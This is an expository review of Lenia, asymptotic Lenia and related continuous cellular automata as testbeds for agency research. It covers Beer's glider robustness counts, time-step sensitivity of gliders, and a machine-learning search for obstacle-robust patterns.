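# Lenia, Flow-Lenia and regenerating neural cellular automata as testbeds for studying agency

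## The Game of Life as a test case for agency, and the proposal to replace it

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state at each step under one fixed rule. The rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and the states of the cells around it. John von Neumann developed the idea in the 1940s while designing a machine that could copy itself, and his grid allowed each cell 29 states. The Game of Life, or Life for short, is the best-known cellular automaton and has only two states, on and off. The mathematician John Conway devised it, and Martin Gardner introduced it to readers of *Scientific American* in 1970.

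In the Game of Life, each cell has eight neighbours, including diagonals. An off cell with exactly three on neighbours turns on, and an on cell with two or three on neighbours stays on. Every other cell is off at the next step. A lone on cell or pair of on cells therefore vanishes at the next step, as Gardner noted in *The Game of Life, Part I* (1970). In a horizontal row of three on cells, the middle cell has two on neighbours and stays on, the end cells have one each and turn off, and the cells directly above and below the middle have three each and turn on. The row becomes vertical, then horizontal again, and keeps alternating forever.

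The most important pattern here is the glider, which the LifeWiki's page *Glider* credits to Richard K. Guy in 1969. It has five on cells inside a three-by-three box. Over four steps it changes shape and then returns to its original form, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells stay in place, turning on ahead of the pattern and off behind it, so any given cell belongs to the glider for only a few steps.

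### A world with no agent built in

Most theories of agency start by assuming an agent that is separate from its environment, receives observations and takes actions. The Game of Life has no such agent built in. Its rules fit in a few sentences, and its state at any moment is a list of which cells are on and off. A pattern in the grid can therefore count as an agent only because of what it does. This makes Life useful as a testbed, since anyone who proposes a criterion for agency can check it against every cell at every step.

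In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Alex Flint (2021) gave another reason for working in such a simple world. The essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Flint argued that people live among things that gather resources and act, and so stop noticing how remarkable it is that physics permits them, a habit they don't have with Life. On the same forum, Alex Altair (2022), in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, counted six pieces of alignment work since 2019 that had used Life, including SafeLife, a set of safety tests for reinforcement learning. Altair listed several advantages of Life, including that its runs are exactly repeatable, that no influence can spread faster than a fixed speed, and that an agent inside the grid would be "embedded", made of the same cells as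 everything around it.

A pattern or other system can be called goal-directed to the extent that it reaches the same outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances, by adjusting what it does. A person walking home who finds a road closed takes another road, whereas a wind-up toy pointed at the same front door gets there only if nothing is in the way. A marble in a bowl is harder to classify because it rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns after a push, yet it is far from obvious that it adjusts anything. Formal definitions differ on whether the marble is goal-directed.

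The glider seems to behave like the wind-up toy. If it starts one cell to the left, its whole path shifts one cell to the left. The remaining question, how it responds to disturbances, has an exact answer.

### What a glider can survive

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, borrowed his framework from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They held that living things share a particular organisation, autopoiesis, which means self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and the interactions of those components keep the same network running. The standard example is a living cell, whose reactions build the enzymes and membrane that make those reactions possible.

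Beer examined the glider in these terms in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The components are the states of its cells, and the processes are the applications of Life's rule that turn one set of states into the next. Beer treats the off cells touching the glider's five on cells as part of it, because they have to stay off for the neighbor counts to come out right. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul mapped the whole network, which has 352 processes joined by 5,912 dependencies. Of these processes, 32 produce only waste that the glider sheds as it travels. They call the glider a toy model of an emergent individual, which is a weaker claim than saying it is alive.

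Maturana and Varela also define a system's cognitive domain as the set of all interactions it can go through without losing its identity. Because "cognitive" is a contentious word, Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, suggests "domain of interactions" as a neutral substitute. Beer listed this set for a glider, which nobody could do for a living cell.

The glider alternates between two shapes, a wedge and a rocket, each surrounded by 24 cells if the border is counted as part of the glider. Those cells can be on or off, giving 16,777,216 possible surroundings, and Beer tested every one against both shapes for a single step. Of these, 16,683,428 destroy the glider in either shape. The wedge survives 72,440 (99.57% are lethal) and the rocket survives 22,496 (99.87% are lethal). The survivable surroundings fall into six classes by what the glider becomes. Two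 classes leave it exactly as it would have been on an empty grid, and the other four flip it, turn it or shift it to a different point in its cycle. For the wedge, 43,008 of the 72,440 survivable surroundings reverse its direction of travel.

The glider is fragile because the rule depends on exact counts. An off cell turns on when exactly three of its neighbours are on. In one of Beer's six classes, a cell that has to stay off already has three on neighbours within the glider, so the glider survives only if one particular cell outside it is also on, bringing the count to four. Hardly any arrangement of the 24 surrounding cells meets all such conditions at once.

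Beer's count gives every surrounding equal weight, and the average surrounding has half its cells on, far more than the sparse debris a Life grid settles into. So 99.57% is not a glider's chance of dying in an ordinary run. It also covers only one step. A moving glider enters cells whose states depend on cells further out, so Beer and colleagues later widened the region to 78 cells. Of the roughly 144 quadrillion arrangements with a glider in the middle, about 183 trillion (0.13%) still contain one at the next step.

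In deciding whether a glider has goals, what happens to the gliders that survive a disturbance matters more than how many survive. A glider turned around by a disturbance keeps its new heading as long as the grid ahead is empty, and nothing in its cycle restores the old one. Beer shows that at most four well-chosen disturbances can take a glider from any of its 16 configurations to any other, but whoever arranges the surroundings chooses those disturbances. The glider survives a few disturbances and corrects for none of them, so it has no goal in the working sense.

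### Larger machines and the control question

Five cells may be too few. People have built logic gates in Life and assembled them into working computers, so a large enough pattern could in principle run any program, including one that senses and plans. Flint turns this into a puzzle called the control question. In a grid of 10^30 by 10^30 cells, a designer sets the cells in one corner square, 10^20 on a side, and the rest are set at random. Can the designer choose a corner pattern that makes the whole grid look like a smiley face after 10^60 steps? Flint conjectured that any pattern able to do this would work by perception, cognition and action, and so would be recognisably an AI.

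Brittleness is again the problem. Flint's example of a Life computer that adds whole numbers stops working if almost any one of its on cells turns off at any time. Such a machine is also hard to move, because a large structure in Life moves only by rebuilding itself somewhere else, and it would have to sense and compute while doing so.

Game of Life hobbyists discussed the puzzle in the comments on Flint's essay. Oscar Cunningham pointed out that the random region would soon settle into "ash", small stable or blinking debris, which the machine would have to clear before it could draw anything. Cunningham fired gliders at a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping to carve a path, but a "stalagmite of ash" grew instead. Another commenter, JenniferRM, had seen the same thing in a separate attempt. Dave Greene later reported a year of real progress on clearing mechanisms and thought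 that a success rate above 99% might be possible.

Such progress counts against Flint's conjecture. The user itaibn0 argued that ash is statistically much the same everywhere, so one fixed clearing routine would work across the entire grid. Running that routine would take very little intelligence, even though finding it might take a great deal. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, made the related objection that the designer knows the rule and the probability of each starting arrangement in advance, whereas a real AI would have to learn them. If they are right, a pattern could pass Flint's test by reliably running a fixed routine, with little of the adjustment that goal-directedness requires.

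### The case for continuous automata

Two commenters on LessWrong proposed replacing Life with automata whose cells take a continuous range of values. The first, who writes as "the gears to ascension", replied to Flint's essay in 2022 or early 2023. The commenter quoted Flint's remark about how sensitive Life's constructions are and suggested that the problem "may be more tractable in Lenia". Bert Chan's *Lenia* (2018) starts from Life, replaces its on and off states with values between 0 and 1, and replaces the eight neighbours with a weighted sum over a disc of cells. Because Lenia is smooth, the commenter argued, a change at the level of cells takes many steps to play out. Gliders in smooth automata can also move freely relative to one another, and researchers could use gradient descent to produce complex patterns on which to test methods for detecting agency.

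The second proposal appeared in the comments on Altair's post of 11 December 2022. A reader asked whether Lenia and its relatives were any use, and rorygreig replied, evidently the Rory Greig who co-organised an alignment workshop at ALIFE, the main conference on artificial life. Greig thought that continuous automata seem able to support much more robust and complex behaviour than discrete ones, which makes them look less like toys, and pointed to research that had already used machine learning to find robust "agents" in Lenia. Greig proposed repeating that research, then looking for a measure that would pick out the "agents" automatically, and seeing whether optimising for that measure produces anything people would recognise as an individual. Greig said that much of the motivation was fun, and that this was not necessarily the most promising direction for alignment.

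The greatest practical difference between Lenia and Life is how well they suit gradient descent, which improves a design by repeatedly calculating which tiny change to each number would raise a score and making those changes. In Life, the smallest possible edit flips a whole cell, which may have no effect or may make the pattern collapse. In Lenia, a researcher can change a cell's value or one of the rule's parameters by a thousandth and trace the effect through the steps that follow.

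That convenience has a drawback, which Flint had noticed in the same discussion. The user evhub brought up neural cellular automata, in which a small trained network serves as the rule and the grid grows into a chosen picture. Flint was impressed but pointed out that training changes the rule, whereas the control question is about what one can build under a fixed rule. A search that can change the rule until a sturdy pattern appears shows that such patterns are possible under some rule, but their sturdiness is partly due to the rule it found.

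Neither commenter gave a figure for sturdiness to compare with Beer's. There is no obvious way to repeat his enumeration on a continuous grid, which has no finite list of surroundings to try. But in a 2025 thesis, Gaul, one of Beer's co-authors, extended the underlying analysis to automata with larger neighbourhoods and from there to RealLife, a version of Life in continuous space.

Flint replied that the Lenia suggestion was interesting, but that the real question is "whether it is possible within our physics", where "it" means a small object steering a much larger region into a chosen state. Flint used Life to make this question vivid, so a substitute would be better only if it resembled the real world in the features that decide the answer. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already named two features of real physics that Life lacks: conservation of quantities such as energy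 and momentum, and reversibility, which means that no two different states lead to the same next state. In a reversible world, a machine can clear up disorder only by moving it elsewhere, so it needs something like fuel, and it can succeed only if its surroundings are favourable to begin with.

Altair proposed switching to reversible automata such as Critters, where colliding patterns cannot both vanish without trace. Lenia does not solve this problem. It clips cell values to between 0 and 1, so different states can lead to the same next state, and its original form conserves nothing, although the later variant Flow-Lenia conserves total matter. Greig's argument still holds, because it never depended on resemblance to physics. Measuring what makes a pattern an individual, or whether it pursues anything, requires patterns that stay intact when disturbed, and Life has very few of them.

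## How Lenia works and how stable its patterns are

Every cell in a Lenia grid holds a number between 0 and 1, which one can picture as a shade of grey. Each step of the rule updates all the numbers at once, in four operations.

### One step of the rule

The first operation takes a weighted average of the cells around a given cell. The weights make up the kernel, which in Lenia is usually a ring, so cells at a medium distance count most and cells very near or very far away count little. The weights add up to 1, so the average, u, lies between 0 and 1, as the cell values do.

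The second operation turns u into a growth value:

G(u) = 2·exp(−(u − μ)² / (2σ²)) − 1

This is a bell curve stretched to run from −1 to +1. It peaks where u equals μ, and σ sets the width of the peak. The third operation multiplies the growth value by the time step, dt, and adds the result to the cell's value. The fourth clips that value, setting anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0.

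Orbium, the best-known Lenia glider, exists under a rule with μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.015. Growth is positive only when u, which measures how full a cell's surroundings are, is between about 0.132 and 0.168. A cell therefore gains when its surroundings are roughly 15% full and loses when they are emptier or more crowded. For example, with dt = 0.1, a cell at 0.5 rises to 0.6 if u is 0.15 (growth of +1), falls to about 0.48 if u is 0.17 (growth of about −0.18), and falls to 0.4 if u is 0.30 (growth of −1).

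*Lenia and Expanded Universe* (Chan, 2020) describes Life in the same scheme. Life's kernel gives each of the eight neighbours a weight of 1, so the sum is the number of neighbours that are on. Growth is +1 for a sum of three, 0 for two and −1 for anything else, and the time step is 1. With clipping, these settings reproduce Conway's rules exactly. When the sum is three, an off cell goes from 0 to 1, and an on cell would reach 2 but is clipped to 1. When the sum is two, each cell keeps its state. For any other sum, an on cell falls to 0, and an off cell would fall to −1 but is clipped to 0.

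A single cell matters much less in Lenia than in Life, where one extra neighbour often decides whether a cell turns on. In Lenia, a kernel with a radius of 13 cells covers about 530 cells, and under Orbium's rule the heaviest weight is only about 0.005. Switching one cell from 0 to 1 therefore moves u by at most 0.005 anywhere on the grid, while the band of u that allows growth is 0.035 wide. Scattered errors also tend to cancel out in the average, but errors in the same direction add up. If a pattern became 12% brighter all over, a cell with u at the ideal 0.15 would have u at 0.168, and its growth would fall from the maximum to zero.

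### How a pattern moves

On an empty grid u is 0, growth is −1, and the clip holds every cell at 0. A localized pattern lasts only if growth in some of its cells makes up for decay in others, and it moves if the growth and decay happen in different places. Some empty cells just ahead of a glider have enough of the glider inside their ring to bring u into the growth band, so they start to fill. Towards the back, u is outside the band and cells fade. Gliders have to be asymmetric, because a pattern with matching front and back would grow equally at both ends and stay in place.

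Cells stay in place, as in Life, but change gradually, needing at least ten steps of 0.1 to go from 0 to 1. A cell can gain brightness without taking it from its neighbours, so a pattern's total brightness can rise or fall, unlike in Flow-Lenia. A Lenia pattern can therefore fail by fading to nothing or by growing until it fills the grid.

### Chan's catalogue

In *Lenia*, Chan reported more than 400 "species" of pattern in 18 families. Many came from interactive evolution, in which software proposes variants and a person picks the promising ones. A Lenia species is a pattern together with the rule that supports it, so this count isn't comparable to a count of patterns in Life, which all share one rule. The growth function of one species will often destroy another. Flint's caution about searches that can change the rule also applies to much of this catalogue.

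Chan also described the patterns as resilient and adaptive. Chan based this on watching them in the simulator, including their collisions, and did not count trials as Beer did for Life's glider. Two years later Chan narrowed the account of collisions, reporting that only one of the 18 families, the Orbidae, survives them in the original Lenia. Two Orbium gliders that meet often bounce off each other and occasionally stick together as a composite pattern. In the other families, colliding patterns lose their organisation and die.

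Lenia's advantage over Life therefore rests on a small part of the catalogue. Orbium can collide with another moving pattern and stay intact, which a Life glider almost never does, but Chan's evidence doesn't show that this is typical of Lenia.

### More kernels and more channels

The 2020 paper extended the rule in three ways. Grids could have three or more dimensions. A cell could use several kernels, each with its own radius and growth function, and add up their weighted effects. The world could also consist of several overlaid grids, called channels, with some kernels reading one channel and changing another. Chan noted that the resulting system is close to a recurrent convolutional neural network.

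These extensions make the space of possible rules enormous. With three dimensions, three channels and three kernels within each channel, plus one for each ordered pair of different channels, a rule has 15 kernels and 105 adjustable numbers, and a pattern 20 cells across has 24,000 cell values. Chan used software to generate or mutate rules and patterns and discard any that vanished or took over the grid, then chose among the survivors for novelty, appearance and promise. This filter tests whether a pattern persists when undisturbed, but not whether it survives a disturbance.

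With several kernels or channels, many kinds of pattern keep their organisation after a collision. Chan suggested that some kernels may act as a repelling force between individual patterns. Self-replication, which Chan had not found in the original Lenia, also appeared: a pattern develops into two similar parts, which become full patterns and drift apart. In some rules this happens only when patterns crowd together, and one division then sets off others. Some patterns shed smaller ones as they move. In multi-channel rules, one channel may form an outer shell while another forms a central mass, and a few rules support several distinct types of pattern that switch type after a collision.

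The oddest discovery was a three-dimensional world of "snakes" and motionless "food dots". A snake grows or shrinks at its ends, and when a growing end touches a dot, it absorbs the dot and the snake becomes slightly longer. Snakes also turn a little towards dots within reach. Chan wrote that this gives an illusion of the snake pursuing food. That wording seems right, because the turning could follow directly from the dot falling inside the kernel of the cells at the snake's tip. Chan ran no test that could distinguish pursuit from this effect, such as moving the dot or putting something in the way.

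### What happens as the time step shrinks

Changing the time step tests the intuition that continuous automata should be sturdier than Life because they are smoother. Lenia's update has the form of Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate a differential equation. The method calculates the current rate of change, applies it for a short time dt, and repeats. In a simulation of two orbiting bodies, a smaller dt brings the result closer to the true orbit. Chan tried smaller time steps, larger kernels and higher numerical precision on Orbium, and each time the glider became smoother and seemed to approach an ideal form.

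Some Lenia patterns are stable only within a limited range of time step sizes (dt). *Step Size is a Consequential Parameter in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Davis and Bongard, 2022) describes a small glider, from a Lenia rule named *Scutium gravidus*, that persists for dt between about 0.245 and 0.978 and vanishes outside that range. A wider glider with the same kernel and growth function does best near 0.1, though even there it can break down after thousands of steps. At larger dt it tends to grow without limit, and at smaller dt it disappears.

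The step size can also change how a surviving pattern moves. In Glaberish, a version of Lenia in which growth depends on the cell's own state as well as its surroundings, Davis and Bongard started the same pattern at several step sizes. It hopped along at 0.1, wandered at 0.025 and followed a corkscrew path at 0.0125. The step size alone accounts for these differences, which is a reason to be cautious about reading a temperament into a pattern's way of moving.

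*Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of Gliders in (Dis)Continuous Systems* (Davis, 2024), a later and wider survey, varied the time step and kernel radius for 19 gliders in six kinds of system, including Lenia, neural cellular automata and a simulated chemical reaction. In most of the cellular automata runs, a glider counted as alive while the sum of its cell values stayed within about 30% of its starting value. About half of the gliders, including three of the five from Lenia, failed at some fine setting but survived at a coarser one. Orbium was not one of them, which fitted Chan's earlier result.

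But Davis seldom used a step size below 0.01. Kojima and Ikegami (2023), in *Implementation of Lenia as a Reaction-Diffusion System*, had run Orbium at 0.002 and at 0.5, and it vanished at both. Orbium seems to have the same weakness as the other patterns, but at smaller step sizes.

Calcaterra and Boldt (2022) proved in *Existence of Life in Lenia* that as the simulation's steps shrink, its successive approximations converge to a solution of a definite equation, even though the equation is discontinuous. Lenia therefore has a true continuous limit, and the simulation need not go wrong at very small steps. However, many of the gliders people have found, apparently including Orbium, do not exist in that limit.

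### Why finer steps can destroy a glider

The time step dt can change the outcome of a simulation even when the rule and starting grid are the same. This is easy to see on a grid where every cell has the same value, because u then equals that value and the sums can be done by hand. Suppose Orbium's rule starts with every cell at 1. At dt = 0.1, the cells fall together through 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.2. The next step takes them to about 0.1, past the growth band between 0.132 and 0.168, and the grid empties. At dt = 0.01, the cells slow down as they near the band and stop at about 0.168, where growth is zero, so the grid stays grey.

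Gliders are harder to analyse, but the same effect occurs whenever cells can change by a tenth of their full range before the next calculation of u. A coarse step amounts to a different rule with a built-in delay. Davis suggested something similar as the most mundane explanation, that the written equations may be wrong for the glider and coarse steps happen to approximate equations that suit it. Searches run at dt = 0.1 do not seem to just select patterns that depend on that step size. Davis had predicted that each glider would be stable around the settings at which people found it, but the prediction failed. Two gliders that had evolved at 0.1 were more stable at slightly smaller steps.

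Rounding also affects stability. At a step size of 0.24, just below its limit, the small *Scutium gravidus* glider lasted 1,024 steps with 16-bit numbers but died with the more accurate 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Davis speculated that some rules are so close to the border between order and chaos that tiny errors change the outcome.

Kojima and Ikegami hypothesised that clipping at intervals of about 0.1 stabilises Orbium. To test this, they ran Lenia at a time step of 0.002 and applied the upper clip, which cuts values above 1 back to 1, only once every 0.1 units of time. The pattern still failed. To their surprise, Orbium survived at this step when they removed the upper clip altogether, but at a step of 0.1 removing it made the pattern collapse. The upper clip therefore harms Orbium at very fine steps but is necessary at ordinary ones.

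### Lenia without the clip

Kawaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing asymptotics to the state-updating rule in Lenia*, had already proposed a version that needs no clip. In asymptotic Lenia, u sets a target value T between 0 and 1, and the cell moves part of the way towards it:

new value = old value + dt·(T(u) − old value)

T is usually the old growth function rescaled, (G + 1)/2. With the numbers used earlier, a cell at 0.5 goes to 0.55 if u is 0.15, to about 0.49 if u is 0.17 and to 0.45 if u is 0.30. If dt is at most 1, the new value lies between the old value and the target, so it stays between 0 and 1.

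The change also affects how cells behave. In the original Lenia, u sets only how fast a cell's value changes and in which direction, so a cell whose u stays at 0.17 falls to 0. In asymptotic Lenia, the same cell settles at about 0.41. A given neighbourhood therefore leads to different outcomes in the two versions, so it makes sense that their gliders have different shapes.

They also tolerate fine time steps better. Kojima and Ikegami found that a glider in asymptotic Lenia disappeared at a large step but survived at 0.002. They then rebuilt the system as a set of diffusing and reacting substances, with 40 auxiliary substances in place of the kernel, and the glider still moved correctly over four million steps of 0.00001. This glider, at least, appears to be a solution of the continuous equation rather than an effect of the step size.

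Kojima and Ikegami's conclusion that asymptotic Lenia doesn't depend on the time step was too general. Davis (2024), in *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*, found a glider in the same system that persisted for 100 steps at dt = 0.20 but disappeared sooner at both 0.17 and 0.26. The glider's target function has a much narrower peak than Orbium's growth function. Davis also mapped which combinations of time step and kernel radius keep the glider alive, and the border of that region stayed ragged on zooming in, like a fractal. Near such a border, a tiny change in either setting can determine whether the glider survives. Removing the clip eliminates one cause of time-step dependence, but evidently there are others.

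These results have limited bearing on Lenia's value as a testbed. A glider that needs dt = 0.1 is still a well-defined pattern of the rule with dt = 0.1, just as Life's glider belongs to a rule whose step is 1, and it might withstand many disturbances at that setting. But the results undercut the argument that Lenia's patterns must be robust because Lenia is smooth, so recovery from disturbance has to be measured for each pattern.

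### The continuous Game of Life

In *Continuous Game of Life*, Guillet and Jülicher (2026) describe Lenia's gliders as metastable, meaning that the whole grid has more stable states close to each glider, and an interaction can easily make the glider vanish or explode. They aim for a continuous system that supports unit patterns without this defect, using a rule closer to Conway's.

Life's rule treats on and off cells differently, but Lenia's does not. Guillet and Jülicher restore the distinction by using two averages instead of one. M is a small blur of the cell's immediate surroundings, and N is a blur three times as wide. Together they set a target between 0 and 1, and the cell relaxes towards it, as in asymptotic Lenia, so its value needs no clipping. When M is low, the target is high only if N is in a narrow range around 0.23, but when M is high, N can be in a much broader range around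 0.35.

The typical pattern under this rule has a nucleus, maintained by the broad range, and a thin shell around it, maintained by the narrow range. Guillet and Jülicher call this pattern a cell, but this report calls it a unit because "cell" already means a square of the grid in this field. A unit can divide in two, glide while its shape pulses, or disappear. Changing one of the rule's parameters by 0.03, or about 9%, turns the unit into a motionless "egg" or a glider that travels in circles.

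Interactions often change what a unit does without killing it. A dividing unit can become a glider, and gliders that meet can stop and divide. Nothing then restores the earlier behaviour. Most Lenia patterns fare worse when they collide, but Life's glider similarly survives a few disturbances by turning round.

Left alone, units in the model divide until they fill the available space. To limit this, Guillet and Jülicher added a fixed stock of a resource, which growth uses up and decay returns. As units multiply, the free share of the stock falls, which lowers the growth of every unit. The population stops expanding when the free share falls to about 98.7%, a boundary they call the edge of growth. Below this boundary the grid holds scattered, quiet units, and above it units divide until the grid is full. On a large enough grid, the number of units depends on the size of the stock, not the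 area of the grid. Units at the edge stay stretched out, just short of dividing.

This is a kind of self-regulation, and it reduces the need to tune the rule by hand, because a system that starts out growing reaches the edge by itself. It works much less well when the stock shrinks after the units have formed. Many units then survive below the edge, so the population doesn't return to the level it would have reached by growing. Under some variants of the rule, the system never settles. Filaments spread until the resource runs short, collapse together and start again.

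The resource feedback that Guillet and Jülicher wrote into the equations sets the level at which the population settles, and individual units regulate nothing beyond their own shape. They measured density, the number of units, and how far the rule can change before a lone unit can no longer exist. They did not count how many disturbances a unit survives, but they found that gliding units in some variants readily disappear after a collision. Measurements of robustness come instead from searches that put obstacles in a pattern's path and select the patterns that get past them.

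## Searching for Lenia patterns that survive obstacles

The main search comes from a team at Inria, the French computer science institute, that included Chan. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025), Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues used machine learning to look for Lenia rules whose patterns can run into an obstacle and carry on. A first version, *Learning Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata*, came out in January 2022 and is probably the research that Greig proposed repeating.

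Gliders found by hand often fail to survive obstacles. Orbium, for example, travels steadily across an empty grid, but it died when the team put obstacles in its way. In an earlier write-up, *Learning Sensorimotor Capabilities in Cellular Automata*, the team conceded that Orbium is an easy baseline to beat because its rule has only one kernel.

The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo coined the phrase "sensorimotor agency" for agency that rests on skilled action and not just on staying alive. Hamon and colleagues reduce it to three conditions. A pattern must form its own shape, keep itself whole, and do something functional in its surroundings, which here means getting through a field of obstacles.

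### Building obstacles into the grid

The team used a grid of 256 by 256 cells with two channels. The researchers placed fixed obstacles in the first, and a single rule links it to the second, which holds the patterns. That rule has a kernel with a radius of only four cells and a strongly negative growth function, so it empties the cells that an obstacle covers and has almost no effect elsewhere. An obstacle therefore affects a pattern only on contact, when it empties some of the pattern's cells, and the pattern's later behavior follows from that damage.

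The pattern occupies the second channel, where ten kernels act on it, each with its own growth function. Thirteen numbers describe each kernel and its growth function: the height, width and position of each of three rings in the kernel, the kernel's relative size, the μ and σ of the growth function, and a weight. Two more numbers, the overall kernel radius and the time step, apply to all ten kernels, for a total of 132. The program draws those two at random and keeps them fixed while it adjusts the other 130 and the starting pattern, a square of 40 by 40 cells.

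Gradient descent could not change the number of rings in Chan's kernels. In the team's version, a ring's height can shrink to zero, so gradient descent can gradually remove a ring.

### The search loop

The program scores a rule and its starting square by running the grid for 50 steps and comparing the result, cell by cell, with a picture of a small bright disk at a target position. Gradient descent through all 50 steps then adjusts the rule and the square to reduce the error. A pattern that vanishes or spreads over the grid matches the disk poorly, so reducing the error also discourages these outcomes.

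A cell-by-cell comparison gives no guidance at a distance, however. If the pattern and the disk don't overlap, moving the pattern one cell closer leaves the error as it was. The target must therefore lie near a place that some pattern already reaches. To arrange this, the team used an "intrinsically motivated goal exploration process", a method that researchers first developed to model curiosity in children. (*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) applies the same family of methods to Flow-Lenia.) The program begins with 40 random rules and starting squares, records where each one's matter ends up, and then repeats four steps 120 times:

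1. Pick a target position, usually somewhat further across the grid than earlier patterns have reached.
2. Take from the records the rule and starting square that ended up nearest to it, leaving out any that collapsed or exploded.
3. Adjust them by gradient descent, with eight obstacles in new random places for each 50-step run. One time in five the program makes 125 adjustments. Otherwise it first changes some numbers at random and then makes 15.
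4. Run the result 20 more times among random obstacles, and record its average final position for later rounds to build on.

During training, obstacles appear only in the right half of the grid. The starting square is about 70 cells from the middle, so a pattern has to average roughly 1.4 cells per step to reach the obstacles in time. The search therefore follows a curriculum of gradually harder tasks. It first produces patterns that hold together, then fast ones, then fast ones that get past obstacles.

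In one run, the positions reached by successive ancestors of the pattern that got furthest wandered about the grid instead of following a straight line. A search that always improved the current leader might have missed that route. Because the early rounds matter a great deal, the program discards everything and starts again if it does badly on the first three targets.

### What counts as surviving

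The appendix to *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, a 2024 preprint by Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, describes the full test. A pattern first runs alone for 2,000 steps, forty times as long as in training, and must meet three conditions. Its cell values must add up to more than zero and less than 6,400, about a tenth of what the grid can hold. Its average total must not change by more than a factor of about two between the first 500 steps and the last 500. It must also be one object, with no two parts too far apart for any kernel to connect. The pattern counts as moving if its centre gets more than 100 cells from its starting point within 1,000 steps.

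Each moving pattern then goes through 50 more runs of 2,000 steps with 24 obstacles spread over the whole grid, one at the spot the pattern would have reached by step 1,000. Its robustness is the share of those runs in which it still meets the three conditions at the end. The team's threshold is 0.95, so a pattern has to survive at least 48 of the 50 runs.

In the preprint, "agent" meant any pattern that met the three conditions. In the journal version, such a pattern is a "stable soliton", and "sensorimotor agent" applies only to moving patterns that reach the threshold. The narrower definition is sensible, since a motionless blob can meet the three conditions.

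Hamon and colleagues propose the score as a proxy for the cognitive domain, the set of survivable disturbances that Beer listed in full for the glider in the Game of Life. But their test samples only the kind of disturbance the search had trained on, so a score of 0.95 can't be compared with the glider's 0.43%.

### Ten runs against random search

The team ran the search ten times and saved 1,600 rules with their starting squares. Of these, 486 produced moving patterns, 261 of which reached the robustness threshold. For comparison, the team also drew rules and starting squares at random, using the same total of 117,000 simulations. This random search produced 30 moving patterns, 20 of them robust. About 1% of its trials produced localized patterns, but most of these did not move.

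The curriculum search did not raise the share of moving patterns that are robust, which was 54%, compared with 67% for random search. The random search figure is imprecise because it is based on only 30 moving patterns, and the curriculum figure combines very uneven runs. Two of the ten curriculum runs produced 183 of the 261 robust patterns, and 98% of the moving patterns in those two runs were robust. In the other eight runs the share was 26%. One of those eight found no robust patterns, and two found only one each.

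The 261 patterns are not independent discoveries either. Each round of the curriculum search starts from an earlier result, so a run that finds a good rule goes on to save many variants of it, while random search's 20 patterns are unrelated to one another. The curriculum search's advantage is probably much smaller than 261 to 20 if we count distinct kinds of pattern, though nobody has sorted the patterns that way.

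The gain in speed is clearer. All 91 patterns that averaged more than one cell per step among obstacles came from the curriculum search. Of the patterns with robustness above 0.95, the ten fastest from that search averaged 1.94 cells per step among obstacles, against 0.53 for the ten fastest from random search and 0.34 for the ten fastest in Chan's hand-found collection. Faster patterns run into more obstacles in 2,000 steps, so the same survival score is harder for them to reach.

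Orbium dies in the obstacle test, but at least ten of Chan's hand-found patterns pass it, although they move slowly. The team cautions that the comparison with Chan's hand search is rough, because nobody knows how many trials that search took, and Chan used different kernels and settings.

### Taking the search apart

To find out which parts of the method matter, the team removed them one at a time.

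Without obstacles in training, the search produced patterns that were faster on an empty grid but much less robust, especially to moving obstacles. Even at equal speed, they survived less often than patterns from the full search. This is the best evidence that training among obstacles builds robustness, which the 54% and 67% alone would not establish.

Replacing gradient descent with random changes and keeping the best of the same number of attempts mostly produced patterns that exploded or vanished. Choosing targets evenly over the whole grid gave 110 moving patterns, compared with 30 from random search and 486 from choosing targets a little beyond earlier successes. Even spacing gave fewer than 486 because the program spent many rounds on targets that no pattern could yet reach. Hamon and colleagues expect that this version would catch up with enough computing time.

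### Disturbances the search never trained on

The team then tested the ten best patterns from each source on nine kinds of disturbance at five strengths each, 45 tests in all, with ten runs per test. The table shows the average share of runs the patterns survived in some of these tests.

| Disturbance | Curriculum search | Random search | Hand-found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 still obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
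| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Obstacles moving 3 cells per step | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Each cell has a 20% chance of updating at each step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise in every cell's update (standard deviation 1.0) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Noise in every cell's update (standard deviation 1.4) | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
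| Heavy noise over the starting square (standard deviation 4.5) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Kernels shrunk to 15% of their radius | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The groups survive still obstacles about equally well, as expected, since all thirty patterns had to pass a test with still obstacles to be included. They differ when the obstacles move. Survival drops at roughly the point where the obstacles become faster than the patterns, which is below half a cell per step for the hand-found group and two or three cells per step for the group from the curriculum search. Speed probably explains much of the difference, since a slow pattern can't escape an obstacle that comes up behind it, but it doesn't explain all of it, because the patterns trained without obstacles did worse at equal speed.

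When the team added random noise to every cell's update, the ranking reversed, with the hand-found patterns doing best and the trained ones worst. The noise is severe, since a standard deviation of 1 is as large as the strongest growth that one growth function can produce. Still, training had exposed the patterns to obstacles but never to noise, and their toughness against obstacles did not carry over. The 91 fast patterns as a group did better than the ten fastest under noise of standard deviation 1.0 (0.51 against 0.32) but worse with obstacles moving at two cells per step (0.34 against 0.71). Selecting for speed among obstacles seems to have reduced tolerance of noise.

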